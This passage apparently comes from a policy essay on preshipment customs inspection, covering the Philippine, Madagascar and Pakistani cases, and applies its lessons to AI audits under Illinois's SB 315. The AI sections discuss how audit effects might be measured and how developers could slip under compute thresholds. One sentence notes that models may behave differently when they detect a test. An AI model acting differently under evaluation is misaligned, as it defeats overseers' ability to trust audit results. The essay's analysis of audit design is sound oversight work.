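Undervaluation lowers the overall ratio, while misclassification leaves it unchanged but makes the ratios for individual goods vary more, so Yang measured that spread too. Only 39 countries had suitable records, and nine of those countries had them from both before and after inspection began. In the first five years of a programme, the overall ratio improved by about 7% and the spread across 82 groups of goods narrowed. After that, the improvement in the overall ratio disappeared, and the evidence of better classification became too weak to rely on.

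Duties in these countries rose by about 26% over the same early years, so higher declared values explain less than a third of the increase. Better classification could account for some of the rest. Officers might also have stopped granting false exemptions, which would raise revenue without changing the recorded value of imports. Some of the increase may have been unrelated to inspection.

One of the method's weaknesses is that import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't. If freight adds 5% to the cost of goods, importers could understate everything by about 5% and the two totals would still match. Looking at changes within a country solves this problem only if freight costs don't change when inspection starts.

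Both records can also contain the same false price. A supplier who writes a low invoice to help the importer may give the same invoice to its own customs service, and the comparison then shows no discrepancy. Yang argued that importers had little reason to falsify export records, because customs services hardly ever exchanged them. This argument is strongest when a corrupt officer alters the figures on arrival.

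Discrepancies can also be innocent. *Containing Tariff Evasion* (Anne, Chalendard and colleagues, 2023) used container numbers to match French export declarations with Malagasy import declarations for 2014–2016. On average, the French value was only 6% higher than the Malagasy value. For more than two-fifths of the containers, the differences increased the importer's duty, so tax evasion is unlikely to explain them. The two countries' declarations listed the same set of products for only half of the containers, but most of the misclassifications did not change the tariff rate.

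Even so, some of these errors were serious fraud. Madagascar would have collected 24% more tariff revenue on this trade if importers had declared what the French records showed, and five importers accounted for three-quarters of the loss. A national average can therefore look harmless even when a few companies cheat on a large scale. Trade records are a better guide to whether a country's fraud is growing or shrinking than to how much there is.

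### Results from single countries

*Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption* (Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga, 2006) models how inspection affects the information customs has and the incentives for importers and officers to collude. It concludes that inspection could either reduce or increase fraud.

Both results are possible. For the $100,000 shipment of machinery invoiced at $60,000, the inspection report gives an honest officer proof that the importer is trying to evade $8,000 in duty. A corrupt officer, who might otherwise only have suspected a low price, learns from the same report that ignoring it is worth up to $8,000 to the importer. Officers may also stop checking prices themselves once a company is doing it. If the company then makes mistakes, or nobody reads its reports, more false invoices get through than before.

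Anson and colleagues found that inspection reduced underinvoicing in the Philippines and increased it in Argentina and Indonesia. Their earlier working paper, Cadot, Ansón and Olarreaga (2003), had the same results for Argentina and the Philippines but found no significant effect in Indonesia. The Indonesian finding evidently depends on choices that changed between the two versions, so it is weak evidence that inspection did harm there. The Philippine success is also uncertain, because Yang found in a separate study that importers moved trade into channels that the inspectors did not cover.

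These results don't contradict Yang's cross-country finding. An average gain across 19 countries is compatible with losses in some of them, and duty collections can rise for reasons that don't affect invoices.

More favourable evidence comes from an African country that Chalendard (2015) had to keep anonymous in *Use of Internal Information, External Information Acquisition and Customs Underreporting*. Chalendard used records from 2013, when the country's inspection company examined some shipments and not others. For about 7,000 combinations of product and trading partner, Chalendard calculated the "trade gap", which is the logarithm of recorded exports minus the logarithm of recorded imports, and tested whether it was smaller where the company inspected a larger share of shipments.

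A ten-point increase in the share inspected, say from 60% to 70%, went with a gap about 3.5% smaller. This could understate the benefit, because a company that chooses risky shipments will tend to inspect the goods with the most fraud. Chalendard tried to correct for this by using the share of each product that passed through the main customs office, which handled the kinds of cargo that the company often inspected but was supposedly no stricter than other offices. The estimated effect doubled to about 7%.

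The correction is less reliable than it sounds. Chalendard supported it by reporting that the main office's share of a product had no significant relationship with the trade gap. But there should be a relationship if goods passing through that office are inspected more and inspection reduces fraud. The effect appears only after the analysis adjusts for taxes and other differences between products. Containerized goods may also be easier or harder to misdeclare than other cargo. The basic finding is still useful, and it held when Chalendard compared recorded weights instead of values. *Using Internal and External Sources of Information to Reduce Customs Evasion* (Chalendard, 2017) again concluded that inspection reduced discrepancies.

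Customs officers were also better at detecting low prices for goods they saw often. In the 2015 analysis, a 1% increase in the number of earlier import declarations for a product was associated with a gap about 0.4% smaller. A government might therefore get some of the benefit of inspection by organizing its own records, though Chalendard didn't compare the costs.

Differences between governments could explain why the results vary so much. Inspection may work best where customs is already competent enough to act on the reports, which would mean that the governments most in need of it benefited least. Chalendard cites work by Jean and Mitaritonna, who found inspection less effective in the least developed countries.

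### When governments used the reports

In Yang's explanation, inspection works only if the client government uses the reports to pursue dishonest importers and officers. A government that hired a company only to satisfy a lender might ignore the reports, as might untrained or corrupt officials. Yang had no measure of how often finance ministries compared the reports with the duty collected, so the cross-country average combines governments that did this with governments that didn't.

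The evidence from Madagascar is more detailed, because researchers could see both the company's valuation and what the customs officer did with it. *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) studies GasyNet, an SGS subsidiary that advises Malagasy customs. Its service was similar to preshipment inspection, except that the advice came when the importer declared the goods in Madagascar. For about 6% of declarations, specialists abroad prepared a detailed report on what each item should have cost.

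GasyNet and customs selected risky declarations, so a direct comparison with the others would be unfair. The researchers instead used the fact that the supply of advice varied between ports and from month to month, even for declarations with the same risk score. Their main estimates for January 2016 to October 2018 were:

- Advice raised the probability that an officer would report fraud by 21.7 percentage points. Officers reported fraud in only 3.2% of declarations without advice.
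- It increased the tax collected by 5.2%, or about $441 on an average declaration, compared with a cost of roughly $250 for the advice.
- It more than doubled the time that officers took to assess a declaration.

Officers reported fraud far more often, but the extra tax they collected was small compared with the suspected fraud, since importers had declared values averaging about 37% below the company's figures. Customs judged officers partly by how often they reported fraud on these declarations, so an officer could meet the target by recording an offence and adding a small amount to the bill.

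Officers also responded less to undervaluation when more tax was at stake. A declaration counted as "high-stakes" if more than $10,000 in tax was due on the company's valuation. When an importer declared half of that valuation, officers raised the declared value by about 22% in lower-stakes cases but only about 10% in high-stakes ones. They also cleared heavily undervalued high-stakes goods faster. An honest officer would have examined these shipments most closely. Bribery is the obvious explanation, though threats from powerful importers could have the same effect, and 31% of officers said they received threats regularly.

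An experiment helped separate the effect of information from the effect of officers' fear of being watched. For 14 weeks from October 2018, the customs service's own analysts wrote detailed comments on randomly selected high-risk declarations. Where GasyNet had not already given advice, the comments raised the rate at which officers reported fraud from 3.2% to 6.3% and increased tax collection by 1%. Only comments with specific evidence, such as a price or an earlier transaction, produced these gains.

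Officers also learned that auditors would later review their handling of another randomly chosen set of declarations. They scanned more of the containers in this set, but did not find more fraud or collect more tax. The test was small, with about 200 such declarations in the main comparison, and it coincided with an election that made a change of customs leadership likely. Customs had also announced no penalties, and in a survey before the experiment, only 6% of officers believed that their service punished unethical behaviour.

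Anne and colleagues found the same weakness in trade from France. Corrections by Malagasy customs reduced the lost tariff revenue by only 1.8%. Corrupt officials could also work around measures other than information. *Corruption in Customs* (2021) describes a new kind of manipulation that appeared when a third party took over assigning declarations to officers.

A report can be useful even if officers never correct a declaration, because an importer who expects customs to know the true price may declare it from the start. Chalendard thought this was happening in the anonymous African country, because inspection was no more or less effective for products that officers had more experience with. The Madagascar study measured corrections to declarations that importers had already made, so it would miss any such deterrence. But importers will adjust their declarations only while they expect customs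 to act on the reports, and they could stop expecting that if customs ignores a few.

### Measuring the effect of an AI audit

AI audits have no equivalent of duty collections, which governments published every year and Yang could follow in many countries, with and without inspection. Anyone studying AI audits has only a few developers to compare and few or no disasters to count.

A long period without a disaster would be very weak evidence that audits work. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that audits halve that chance. The probability of no catastrophe in ten years is about 61% without audits and 78% with them. A safe decade is likely either way, so auditors couldn't take much credit for it. A single catastrophe wouldn't prove that audits were useless, either.

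Comparing developers before and after audits begin would also be difficult. Duty collections were fairly flat before inspection, so a sudden rise was easy to see, but AI models and the precautions around them change every year. Illinois's SB 315 also covers every developer above its size threshold, leaving no unaudited companies of the same kind for comparison.

The number of problems auditors report is easy to count but a poor measure of success. A short list could mean that the developer was careful or that the auditor was lenient. Madagascar's officers reported many more frauds without collecting much more tax, and an auditor could likewise fill a report with minor breaches while missing or playing down a serious one.

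A better measure is how much danger the developer removes because of the audit. For example, an auditor might get a model to give forbidden help with a weapon in 40 of 200 attempts. After the developer makes changes, the auditor makes 200 new attempts that the developer hasn't seen, and four succeed. That improvement is the closest equivalent to a customs officer charging the missing duty. To show that the audit caused it, the auditor would also need to record which problems the developer already knew about and was planning to fix.

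A developer's published test results can also be compared with an outside evaluator's, much as trade records can be compared with each other. Large differences would deserve investigation, but some would be innocent, because the two sides may have used different instructions, tools or versions of the model. Close agreement would mean little if the evaluator relied on the developer's data, just as two customs records can agree because both rest on the same false invoice. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, so good audit results may not carry over to ordinary use.

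The Madagascar experiment suggests that choosing at random what to audit closely could provide stronger evidence from a small number of companies. Suppose five developers have 200 safety procedures between them, such as limits on who can copy a model or rules for pausing a risky training run. Auditors could examine a random half in depth, and a separate team could check all 200 a year later. If the closely audited procedures were working better, the audit would be the likely reason.

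Developers might neglect the other half, which would exaggerate the benefit of audits, or improve everything in case the auditors came back, which would hide it. The researchers in Madagascar looked for a similar shift of effort between customs declarations and found no sign of one. With only five companies, the results would still be imprecise. They would show whether audits improve safety procedures, but not whether those procedures are enough to prevent a catastrophe.

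## How importers moved trade outside inspection

An importer who expects an inspection company to spot a false invoice can either declare the true price or bring the goods in by a route the company doesn't check. Economists call the second response displacement. When the Philippine government closed one gap in its inspection programme, so much trade moved to another gap that Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, could not tell whether duty avoidance had fallen.

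### Exemptions and split shipments

Besides setting a minimum shipment value and excluding certain goods, some governments exempted whole channels of trade from inspection. The Philippines exempted imports for factories in its export processing zones, where licensed manufacturers can bring in materials duty-free. Inspecting these goods could still be useful even though they owed no duty, because an importer could take them out of the zone and sell them domestically. Local informants told Yang that this happened.

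A minimum value for inspection is easier to exploit. Suppose an importer owes 20% duty on machine parts worth $40,000 and wants to declare only $24,000, which would save $3,200. An inspection company would probably notice, so the importer splits the order into parcels, each declared below the minimum. The table uses an assumed cost of $150 per parcel for extra packing, freight and paperwork.

| Minimum value for inspection | Parcels needed | Declared value of each | Added cost | Importer's net gain |
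|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 5 | $4,800 | $750 | $2,450 |
| $2,500 | 10 | $2,400 | $1,500 | $1,700 |
| $500 | 49 | about $490 | $7,350 | −$4,150 |

A low enough minimum makes splitting a shipment unprofitable. It also makes splitting easier to detect, because a customs officer is more likely to notice 49 identical parcels than five. But the government collects more duty only if the importer doesn't find another way to avoid it.

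### When switching pays

Yang models this choice. An importer brings in goods worth *M* at a tariff rate *t* and evades duty on a share *s* of them. The importer's gain from a given method of evasion is:

*B* = *tMs* − *cs*² − *F*

The duty avoided is *tMs*. The cost *F*, such as the cost of setting up a front company, is the same however much the importer smuggles. The cost *cs*² grows faster than the amount smuggled because large-scale fraud is harder to hide. The importer gains most by evading duty on a share *tM*/(2*c*) of the goods.

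Enforcement raises *c* for one method of evasion. An importer with no alternative will then evade less, but one who can use a method with a higher fixed cost and a lower variable cost may switch to it and evade more than before. The invented figures below are for an importer who owes $30,000 in duty.

| | Splitting, before enforcement | Splitting, after enforcement | Using an export zone |
|---|---|---|---|
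| Variable cost, *c* | $30,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Fixed cost, *F* | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Share of duty evaded | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Importer's gain | $7,500 | $3,750 | $6,250 |

At first, splitting is the most profitable method. After enforcement, the zone becomes the most profitable, so the importer switches and evades $22,500 instead of $15,000. An importer who owes only $15,000 would lose money by using the zone, so they keep splitting but evade half as much as before. With these costs, switching pays only for importers who owe more than about $24,500. Displacement should therefore be greatest where tariffs are high and import volumes are large, which is also where the government stands to lose the most duty.

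### The Philippine reform of 1990

Between November 1989 and February 1992, the Philippines required inspection only for imports from nine Asian economies, including Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. At first, shipments declared at less than $5,000 were exempt. The government cut this minimum to $2,500 on 2 May 1990 and to $500 on 1 November, both times without warning.

Yang used records of individual shipments to compare imports from the nine economies with imports from everywhere else, which didn't need inspection. Changes that affected all imports equally, such as higher pay for customs officers, would not distort this comparison.

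Importers reacted quickly to the new minimum. After May, less trade from the nine economies arrived in shipments declared at $2,500 to $5,000, and more arrived in shipments declared just below $2,500. Trade in that lower range also shrank once the minimum fell to $500. Imports from other countries did not shift in this way, so some importers had almost certainly been choosing their declared values to avoid inspection.

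The table shows each type of shipment as a share of imports by value, before and after the change.

| | Nine economies, before | Nine economies, after | Other countries, before | Other countries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared at $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Declared below $500 | 0.25% | 0.30% | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| Sent to export processing zones | 4.9% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

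In Yang's main estimate, the reform cut the share of trade in the $500–$5,000 range by 1.7 percentage points and raised the zones' share by 2.7 points. Hardly any trade moved below $500. Combined use of the three routes rose by about one point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1.5 to +3.5, so the reform could have reduced avoidance a little or made it worse.

Some of the trade that moved to the zones was probably legal. A manufacturer that had been splitting shipments might have moved its factory into a zone, where it owed no duty on its materials. Asian firms might also have been opening factories in the zones for unrelated reasons. Yang found no sign of a separate trend in the nine economies' trade during the 18 months before April 1990, which counts against this second explanation.

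The shift was also larger for goods with higher tariffs, as the model predicts. For a product group with a typical import volume, a tariff ten percentage points higher was associated with a further 1.6% of imports moving to the zones. Importers who only wanted to avoid inspection delays would have had no reason to respond to the tariff.

Part of the shift may have been a late response to an earlier change. The government had extended inspection to six of the nine economies only in October 1989, and setting up in a zone takes time. That part of the shift would still be displacement, but the lower minimum would not have caused it.

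Yang estimates that the reform cost the government $36.8 million between December 1990 and February 1992. About $11 million of this was lost duty, the difference between the $33.3 million lost through the zones and the $21.9 million gained from importers who could no longer use the old exemption. The $11 million figure is as uncertain as the overall change in avoidance.

The other $25 million or so was extra inspection fees, and this part is much more certain. The government paid at least $225 per inspection, and nearly 125,000 shipments fell in the newly covered range. At the average tariff of 17.8%, a $1,000 parcel owes $178 in duty, which is less than the fee to inspect it. By Yang's figures, the new inspections cost $28.0 million and brought in $21.9 million in duty, so the reform would probably have lost money even if no trade had moved to the zones.

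### Why duties could still rise on average

In March 1992, the Philippines extended inspection to essentially all imports. Until then, according to Yang, inspection had covered less than half of them, while other programmes with available figures usually covered 80–90%. Yang's study is therefore evidence about a programme with unusually large gaps.

The extension also ended the comparison, because no uninspected countries remained. Yang's method therefore can't show whether fuller coverage stopped displacement. Fuller coverage probably helped, for instance by removing any reason to pretend that goods from Taiwan came from somewhere else. But it would not by itself have stopped importers from using the export zones, where Yang had found the displacement.

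These results are consistent with Yang's finding that duty collections rose on average across countries, because the displacement study measures the effect of lowering the minimum value, not of starting a programme. Inspection could have raised a lot of revenue from large shipments and none from small ones.

Corrupt officials can change methods too. *Displacing corruption* examines a programme of tariff cuts, which left importers with less duty to evade. Bribes for tariff evasion fell by 60%, but the average bribe per transaction rose by 70%, and officials turned from colluding with importers to extorting money from them.

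### What the Illinois audit law leaves out

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits only of a "large frontier developer". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the California and New York laws, so gaps in the Illinois definitions probably exist in the other two laws too.

A developer counts as large only if it had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that spent a billion dollars of investors' money on a powerful model before selling anything would not need an audit, though it would still have to report serious safety incidents and publish basic facts about the model when releasing it. A developer can't get below the limit by splitting into several companies, because the Illinois General Assembly included affiliates' revenue in the total.

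The developer must also have trained, or begun training, a "frontier model", one that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't stay below the limit by splitting up the training, as an importer might split a shipment. But the definition doesn't explicitly include the computing used to produce training data. A developer could train a large model and use examples it generates to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The smaller model might be nearly as capable and still fall below the limit.

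A model below the limit escapes the audit even if its developer is covered, because the safety framework that the auditor checks only has to cover frontier models. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026, in Chinese).

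backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training, which Illinois also counts. A commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still exceed the limit. If they do, Anthropic needs an audit, but the audit doesn't cover many of its models.

The number of models above the limit may still grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful today. Those projections could be too high if they rest on outside estimates of training compute, which McCandlish said were often too high for Anthropic's models.

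A frontier model must also be general-purpose. A system trained only to design proteins would fall outside the definition no matter how much computing power its training used, even if it could help someone design a toxin.

The rules partly cover internal use. A developer has to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to outsiders, so it can use the model internally for months without publishing a report. 机器之心 describes an Anthropic chart showing three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last clearly more capable than anything the company had released.

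If such models exceed the computing limit, the developer's framework must deal with the risks of using them internally, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows that framework. The developer must also send the state confidential summaries of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months.

The public may learn little about a company's internal use of AI even when an outside evaluator examines it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

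### Would developers move to avoid an audit?

There is no good evidence yet that any developer has limited its training or kept a model in-house to avoid an audit. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, and using less computing saves money regardless of audits. Anthropic also seems to favour a stricter limit, which a company trying to escape oversight would be unlikely to propose. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says the company wrote a bill, now circulating in Congress, that would lower the threshold for frontier systems to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of its present level (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

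Yang's model predicts little displacement under the Illinois law, because developers would gain little by avoiding an audit. If an audit cost $2 million and a bad result led to the maximum $1 million fine for a first violation, a company with billions in revenue would still lose far more by releasing a weaker AI model. Developers would have a much stronger reason to stay below the limit if a bad audit could stop a release. The most likely forms of displacement would then be distilling strong models into smaller ones and, if only public release required an audit, keeping the best models for internal use.

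Developers who kept their models just below 10²⁶ operations to avoid audits would be hard to detect. Yang could see shipments bunching just below the $2,500 minimum because customs recorded a declared value for every shipment. A cluster of models just below the computing threshold would be a similar warning sign, but SB 315 doesn't require transparency reports to state how much computing a developer used.

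### The case for narrow coverage

The Philippine fees are a good reason to exempt small cases, even if some importers abuse the exemption. Audits also have fixed costs. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, but 10% for one with $10 million. Sacks similarly argues that the 10²⁵-FLOP limit could burden smaller developers and favour richer ones (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). Auditing the few companies that train the largest models may also cover most of the danger at a much lower cost.

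This argument is weaker for AI than for customs. The treasury can't lose more than the duty on a $1,000 parcel, but a developer's revenue doesn't limit the harm its model could do. Training compute is a better guide to danger, though it becomes less reliable as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved each year, a model that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take only 10²⁶ in 2028, and so would fall outside the audit requirement just as the requirement came into force.

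Governments have options between full inspection and none. Inspecting a random 2% of the small Philippine shipments would have cost about $560,000, compared with $28 million for all of them, and with heavy enough penalties it might have deterred importers from splitting shipments. An AI regulator could require a short test for dangerous capabilities from developers below the present limits, and a full audit only if their models showed such capabilities.

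## Threats to the inspectors' independence

Even when it inspects every shipment, an inspection company may have reasons to serve someone other than the public. It may have paid officials to win its contract. It depends on fees and contract renewal, so it may avoid risking either. It may also sell other services to the exporters whose prices it checks. The best-known case, in Pakistan, began with alleged bribes for a contract. Swiss and Pakistani investigators and courts dealt with it for 25 years without a lasting conviction.

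### Pakistan's contracts with SGS and Cotecna

Pakistan first hired Cotecna in early 1990, when Benazir Bhutto was prime minister, and ended the contract in late 1991. The next government, under Nawaz Sharif, invited bids in 1992 and chose SGS, but got no further than a letter of intent. Bhutto returned to power in autumn 1993, and her government awarded the work to SGS and Cotecna on 29 September 1994, split equally between them by the country the goods came from. SGS had bought the remaining shares in Cotecna that June, so neither company had much reason to expose the other's mistakes.

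Most of what we know about the commissions comes from Daniel Devaud, a Geneva investigating magistrate who found Bhutto guilty of money laundering in 2003 (Dawn, *Sentencing Order*, 2003). A court later revoked that decision, so Devaud's account is one magistrate's reading of the evidence. He quoted an SGS memo from February 1994 whose author predicted that Bhutto would get the project if she wanted it, "with or without the support of the civil servants". The author added that SGS would need "quick access and cultivation of the top" to match Cotecna's lobbying.

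In March 1994, the head of SGS's government contracts division signed commission agreements with Jens Schlegelmilch, a Geneva lawyer who had advised the Bhutto family for years. In June, Cotecna sent letters promising that, if it won a contract within six months, it would pay a percentage of everything it received from Pakistan, including under renewals. The table gives Devaud's figures for the shares and for the total payments between 1995 and 1997.

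| Recipient | Owner, according to Devaud | Share of SGS's fees | Share of Cotecna's fees | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomer Finance | Bhutto and Bhutto's husband, Asif Ali Zardari | 6% | 6% | $8.19m |
| Nassam Overseas | The then husband of Bhutto's sister | 3% | 3% | $3.81m |
| Jens Schlegelmilch | (paid personally) | 1% | 1.25% | $1.54m |
| Total | | 10% | 10.25% | $13.54m |

The sums are consistent with other evidence. If $8.19 million was 6% of the fees, the fees came to about $137 million, and the Lahore High Court (1999) put Pakistan's payments at $137.5 million. The judges described this as money paid to SGS, but from the arithmetic it seems to cover both companies. Devaud also wrote that Cotecna had paid more than $1.2 million, 6% of its fees under the 1990 contract, to a company belonging to Bhutto's mother.

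### What the commissions were for

Bhutto denied receiving any money from the companies or influencing the award, according to the Geneva Public Prosecutor's *Order to Close the Case* (2008). Zardari denied taking part in it. Schlegelmilch denied bribing anyone and described the work as legal, paid lobbying. SGS also denied paying the family in exchange for business, as Dawn's *Benazir’s Swiss case closed* reports.

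The companies' representatives acknowledged paying a commission but told the Geneva investigators that it came out of the companies' profit margins and did not raise the price to Pakistan. Devaud answered, in the second part of the order in Dawn, that Pakistan should have received the money as a discount. Both statements could be true. The companies might have charged the same price without the commissions, but if they could afford to give away a tenth of their fees, Pakistan could probably have bargained for a lower price.

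The companies owed the commissions only if they won the contract, so the agreements could have been for either a bribe or a lobbyist's success fee. The difference is whether the money went to someone with power over the decision. Devaud concluded that Bhutto could draw on the Bomer account and had used it to help pay for jewellery in London. The jewellers later testified that they had never seen Bhutto in their shop and that someone else had bought the jewels.

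Witnesses also disagreed with Devaud about how Pakistan chose the companies. Devaud wrote that Bhutto awarded the contract over the objections of the customs service. But the customs officer who chaired the evaluation committee testified that the committee had improved the terms for Pakistan and then recommended SGS and Cotecna without outside influence. A former finance minister said that Sharif's government had already settled on SGS. Another official had advised against a contract in 1993 because the costs looked too high for the benefits, but testified that Bhutto hadn't imposed the choice.

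### How the cases ended

| Date | Decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | The Lahore High Court convicts Bhutto and Zardari of corruption and sentences each to five years in prison and an $8.6m fine | Pakistan's Supreme Court sets the verdict aside in April 2001 and orders a new trial |
| April 2001 | Geneva prosecutors close proceedings against the representatives of SGS and Cotecna | |
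| July 2003 | Devaud gives Bhutto and Zardari suspended six-month sentences for money laundering and orders repayment of about $12m | A Geneva court revokes the sentences after the couple object |
| August 2008 | Geneva's chief prosecutor closes the remaining case | Swiss authorities decline to reopen it in 2013 |
| November 2015 | An Islamabad court acquits Zardari | The Islamabad High Court dismisses the prosecutors' appeal in October 2022 |

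The Lahore verdict was set aside because of the judge's conduct. The Express Tribune reports that tapes had surfaced of a phone call in which someone directed the judge, Malik Qayyum, to speed up the case. Qayyum also told the Swiss in 2008, on Pakistan's behalf, that officials had awarded the contracts in good faith.

That letter badly weakened the Swiss case. Until May 2000, Switzerland had no law against bribing foreign officials, so Devaud had pursued the couple for laundering the proceeds of a crime committed in Pakistan. By 2008, Pakistan had passed an amnesty, withdrawn its request for help and described the original investigation as political. The Geneva prosecutor, Daniel Zappelli, found no conclusive evidence to the contrary in the testimony. But a lawyer for Pakistan told a Swiss newspaper that the amnesty "doesn’t mean that no crime was committed" (Dawn).

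Accounts of the 2013 refusal differ. A Pakistani justice official said the Swiss had cited Zardari's immunity as president, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss decline to reopen Zardari graft case*. But The Local reports that Geneva prosecutors pointed to the lack of new evidence and the age of the alleged offences.

The Islamabad court acquitted Zardari because the prosecution relied entirely on photocopies (Dawn); the originals had gone missing. By the time of the appeal, the prosecutors called the evidence weak and wanted to withdraw, and the judges found nothing tangible against Zardari (Dawn's *IHC dismisses NAB appeals against Zardari’s acquittals* (2022)). Bhutto had died in 2007, with no conviction in force. The courts never established that the commissions were bribes or explained why two inspection companies paid a tenth of their fees to win a government contract.

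### Cotecna and the Oil-for-Food Programme

In December 1998, while authorities in Geneva were still investigating Cotecna's chief executive over Pakistan, the United Nations hired the company to inspect goods entering Iraq under the Oil-for-Food Programme. The programme let Iraq sell oil despite sanctions if the money went into a UN-controlled account, mainly to pay for humanitarian goods. Cotecna's job was to authenticate the goods as they arrived, not to value them for duty, so the case is more informative about how an inspection company won and kept a contract than about price checking.

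Suspicion centred on Kojo Annan, the son of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan. Kojo Annan had joined Cotecna in 1995 and was a consultant to it in 1998. The UN set up the Independent Inquiry Committee under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The committee's *Second Interim Report* (2005) concludes that Cotecna won the contract because it was cheapest, offering inspectors at $499 a day when the existing contractor, Lloyd's Register, charged $770.

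The inquiry found no evidence that the Secretary-General had influenced the choice, and not enough evidence to show that he knew Cotecna was bidding. It upheld the second finding in September 2005 after examining new information, including a document suggesting that someone may have told him (ReliefWeb).

The inquiry's findings against Cotecna were more serious. When the press raised the connection in January 1999, the company wrote that Kojo Annan had resigned the previous October. But it went on paying him until 2004, mostly under an agreement not to work for competitors, and disguised the payments by sending them through other companies. The inquiry confirmed payments of $178,187. It listed another $306,305 that might have come from Cotecna, but made no finding about that money. It concluded that Cotecna had made false statements to the public, the UN and the inquiry itself.

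The UN had done little to check its inspector. It didn't obtain the financial statement that its rules required, and it ignored the Swiss investigation. The Secretary-General's review of the allegations lasted one day. The Independent Inquiry Committee thought that Cotecna probably wouldn't have received its contract renewals if the UN had investigated properly. The UN kept the company until the programme ended in November 2003.

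Authentication also left room for large-scale fraud. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) estimates that Iraq's government collected about $1.55 billion in kickbacks on humanitarian goods. For one contract for turbine parts, Iraqi records listed a price of €489,250 plus a 10% kickback, and the supplier reported the total of €538,175 to the UN as the value of the goods. An inspector could correctly confirm that all the parts had arrived without learning of the extra 10%.

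### Fees that reward volume

A company that wins its contract honestly may still have little reason to look hard for fraud. Customs programmes usually pay the company about 1% of the value of every shipment it inspects, and almost nothing extra for finding false invoices.

Suppose a company inspects 1,000 shipments, each truly worth $100,000, and importers have declared 100 of them at $60,000. The tariff is 20%. The table compares routine checks, at $300 each, with more careful ones at $500. It assumes that the government pays 1% of the value the company assesses. (All the figures are invented.)

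| | Routine checks | Careful checks |
|---|---|---|
| False invoices found | 30 | 70 |
| Extra duty due | $240,000 | $560,000 |
| Inspection fees | $972,000 | $988,000 |
| Cost of checking | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Company's profit | $672,000 | $488,000 |

Careful checking brings in another $320,000 in duty, more than the extra $200,000 it costs the company. But the company's fees rise by only $16,000, so its profit falls by $184,000. If the government pays 1% of the invoice value instead, the company gains nothing from finding more fraud.

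The prospect of renewal can give an inspection company a reason to work carefully. If a new contract would bring $1.5 million in profit, careful work pays for itself once it raises the chance of renewal by about 12 percentage points. The incentive depends on the client measuring the company's work and rewarding it. A minister who renews a contract because of a secret commission gives the company no such incentive.

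The Pakistani commissions, whoever received them, were a percentage of the inspection fees, so they also depended on the volume of trade. At a 1% fee, a 6% commission comes to six cents on every $100 of inspected imports, whether the invoice is true or false. The recipients would have gained from wider coverage and a longer contract, but not from better detection.

Wider coverage also benefits the inspection company, even when it loses money for the treasury. When the Philippines extended inspection to small shipments, the government paid more in new fees than it recovered in duty from those shipments. A company with a percentage fee and a minimum charge has no financial reason to warn its client about such a loss.

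Cotecna's work in Iraq shows that a daily rate can create similar problems. UN auditors found that the contract did not let the number of paid inspectors change with the workload. The UN also raised the daily rate from $499 to $600 during the early extensions so that Cotecna could recover the $320,000 it spent repairing its camps. The auditors estimated that the increase brought in $721,029 more than the repairs cost. When the UN reopened the contract to competition in 2001, Cotecna cut its rate to $520.

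### A corrupt client with an honest inspector

Corrupt officials can capture an inspection programme even when the inspector is honest and every report is accurate, because the client government decides what to inspect and what to do with the results. Suppose an inspection company correctly reports that machinery invoiced at $60,000 is worth $100,000. A corrupt customs chief can let a friend pay duty on the lower figure and make a rival pay on the higher one. The company's work is accurate in both cases, and it gives the chief an official document to use against the rival.

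A politician can also arrange for an importer to be exempt from duty. In a separate case, Pakistani prosecutors alleged that Bhutto, Zardari and others had let a businessman import gold and silver duty-free between 1995 and 1997. A court acquitted Zardari in 2014, and the investigating officer disowned the evidence. If a government did grant such an exemption, an inspection company could value the gold correctly and the government would still collect no duty on it.

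An inspection company could refuse to work for a government that misuses its reports, or publish what it knows. Either would probably end the contract, and the government owns the reports and might not want anyone to read them. The company therefore has strong reasons to keep inspecting, collect its fee and treat the misuse as the client's business.

This threat is less direct in AI, where the developer usually hires the auditors. But if a state hired them, officials could use a technically sound audit selectively, for example by enforcing its findings against one developer and ignoring the same findings about another with better political connections.

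### Other business with the companies inspected

Inspection companies sell testing and certification to private firms as well as to governments. An exporter might buy $200,000 of laboratory tests a year from the same company that earns $1,000 for checking the price of the exporter's machinery. The company would then have reason to avoid offending the exporter. The World Trade Organization's rules for preshipment inspection (the PSI Agreement) therefore require governments to ensure that companies guard against conflicts of interest.

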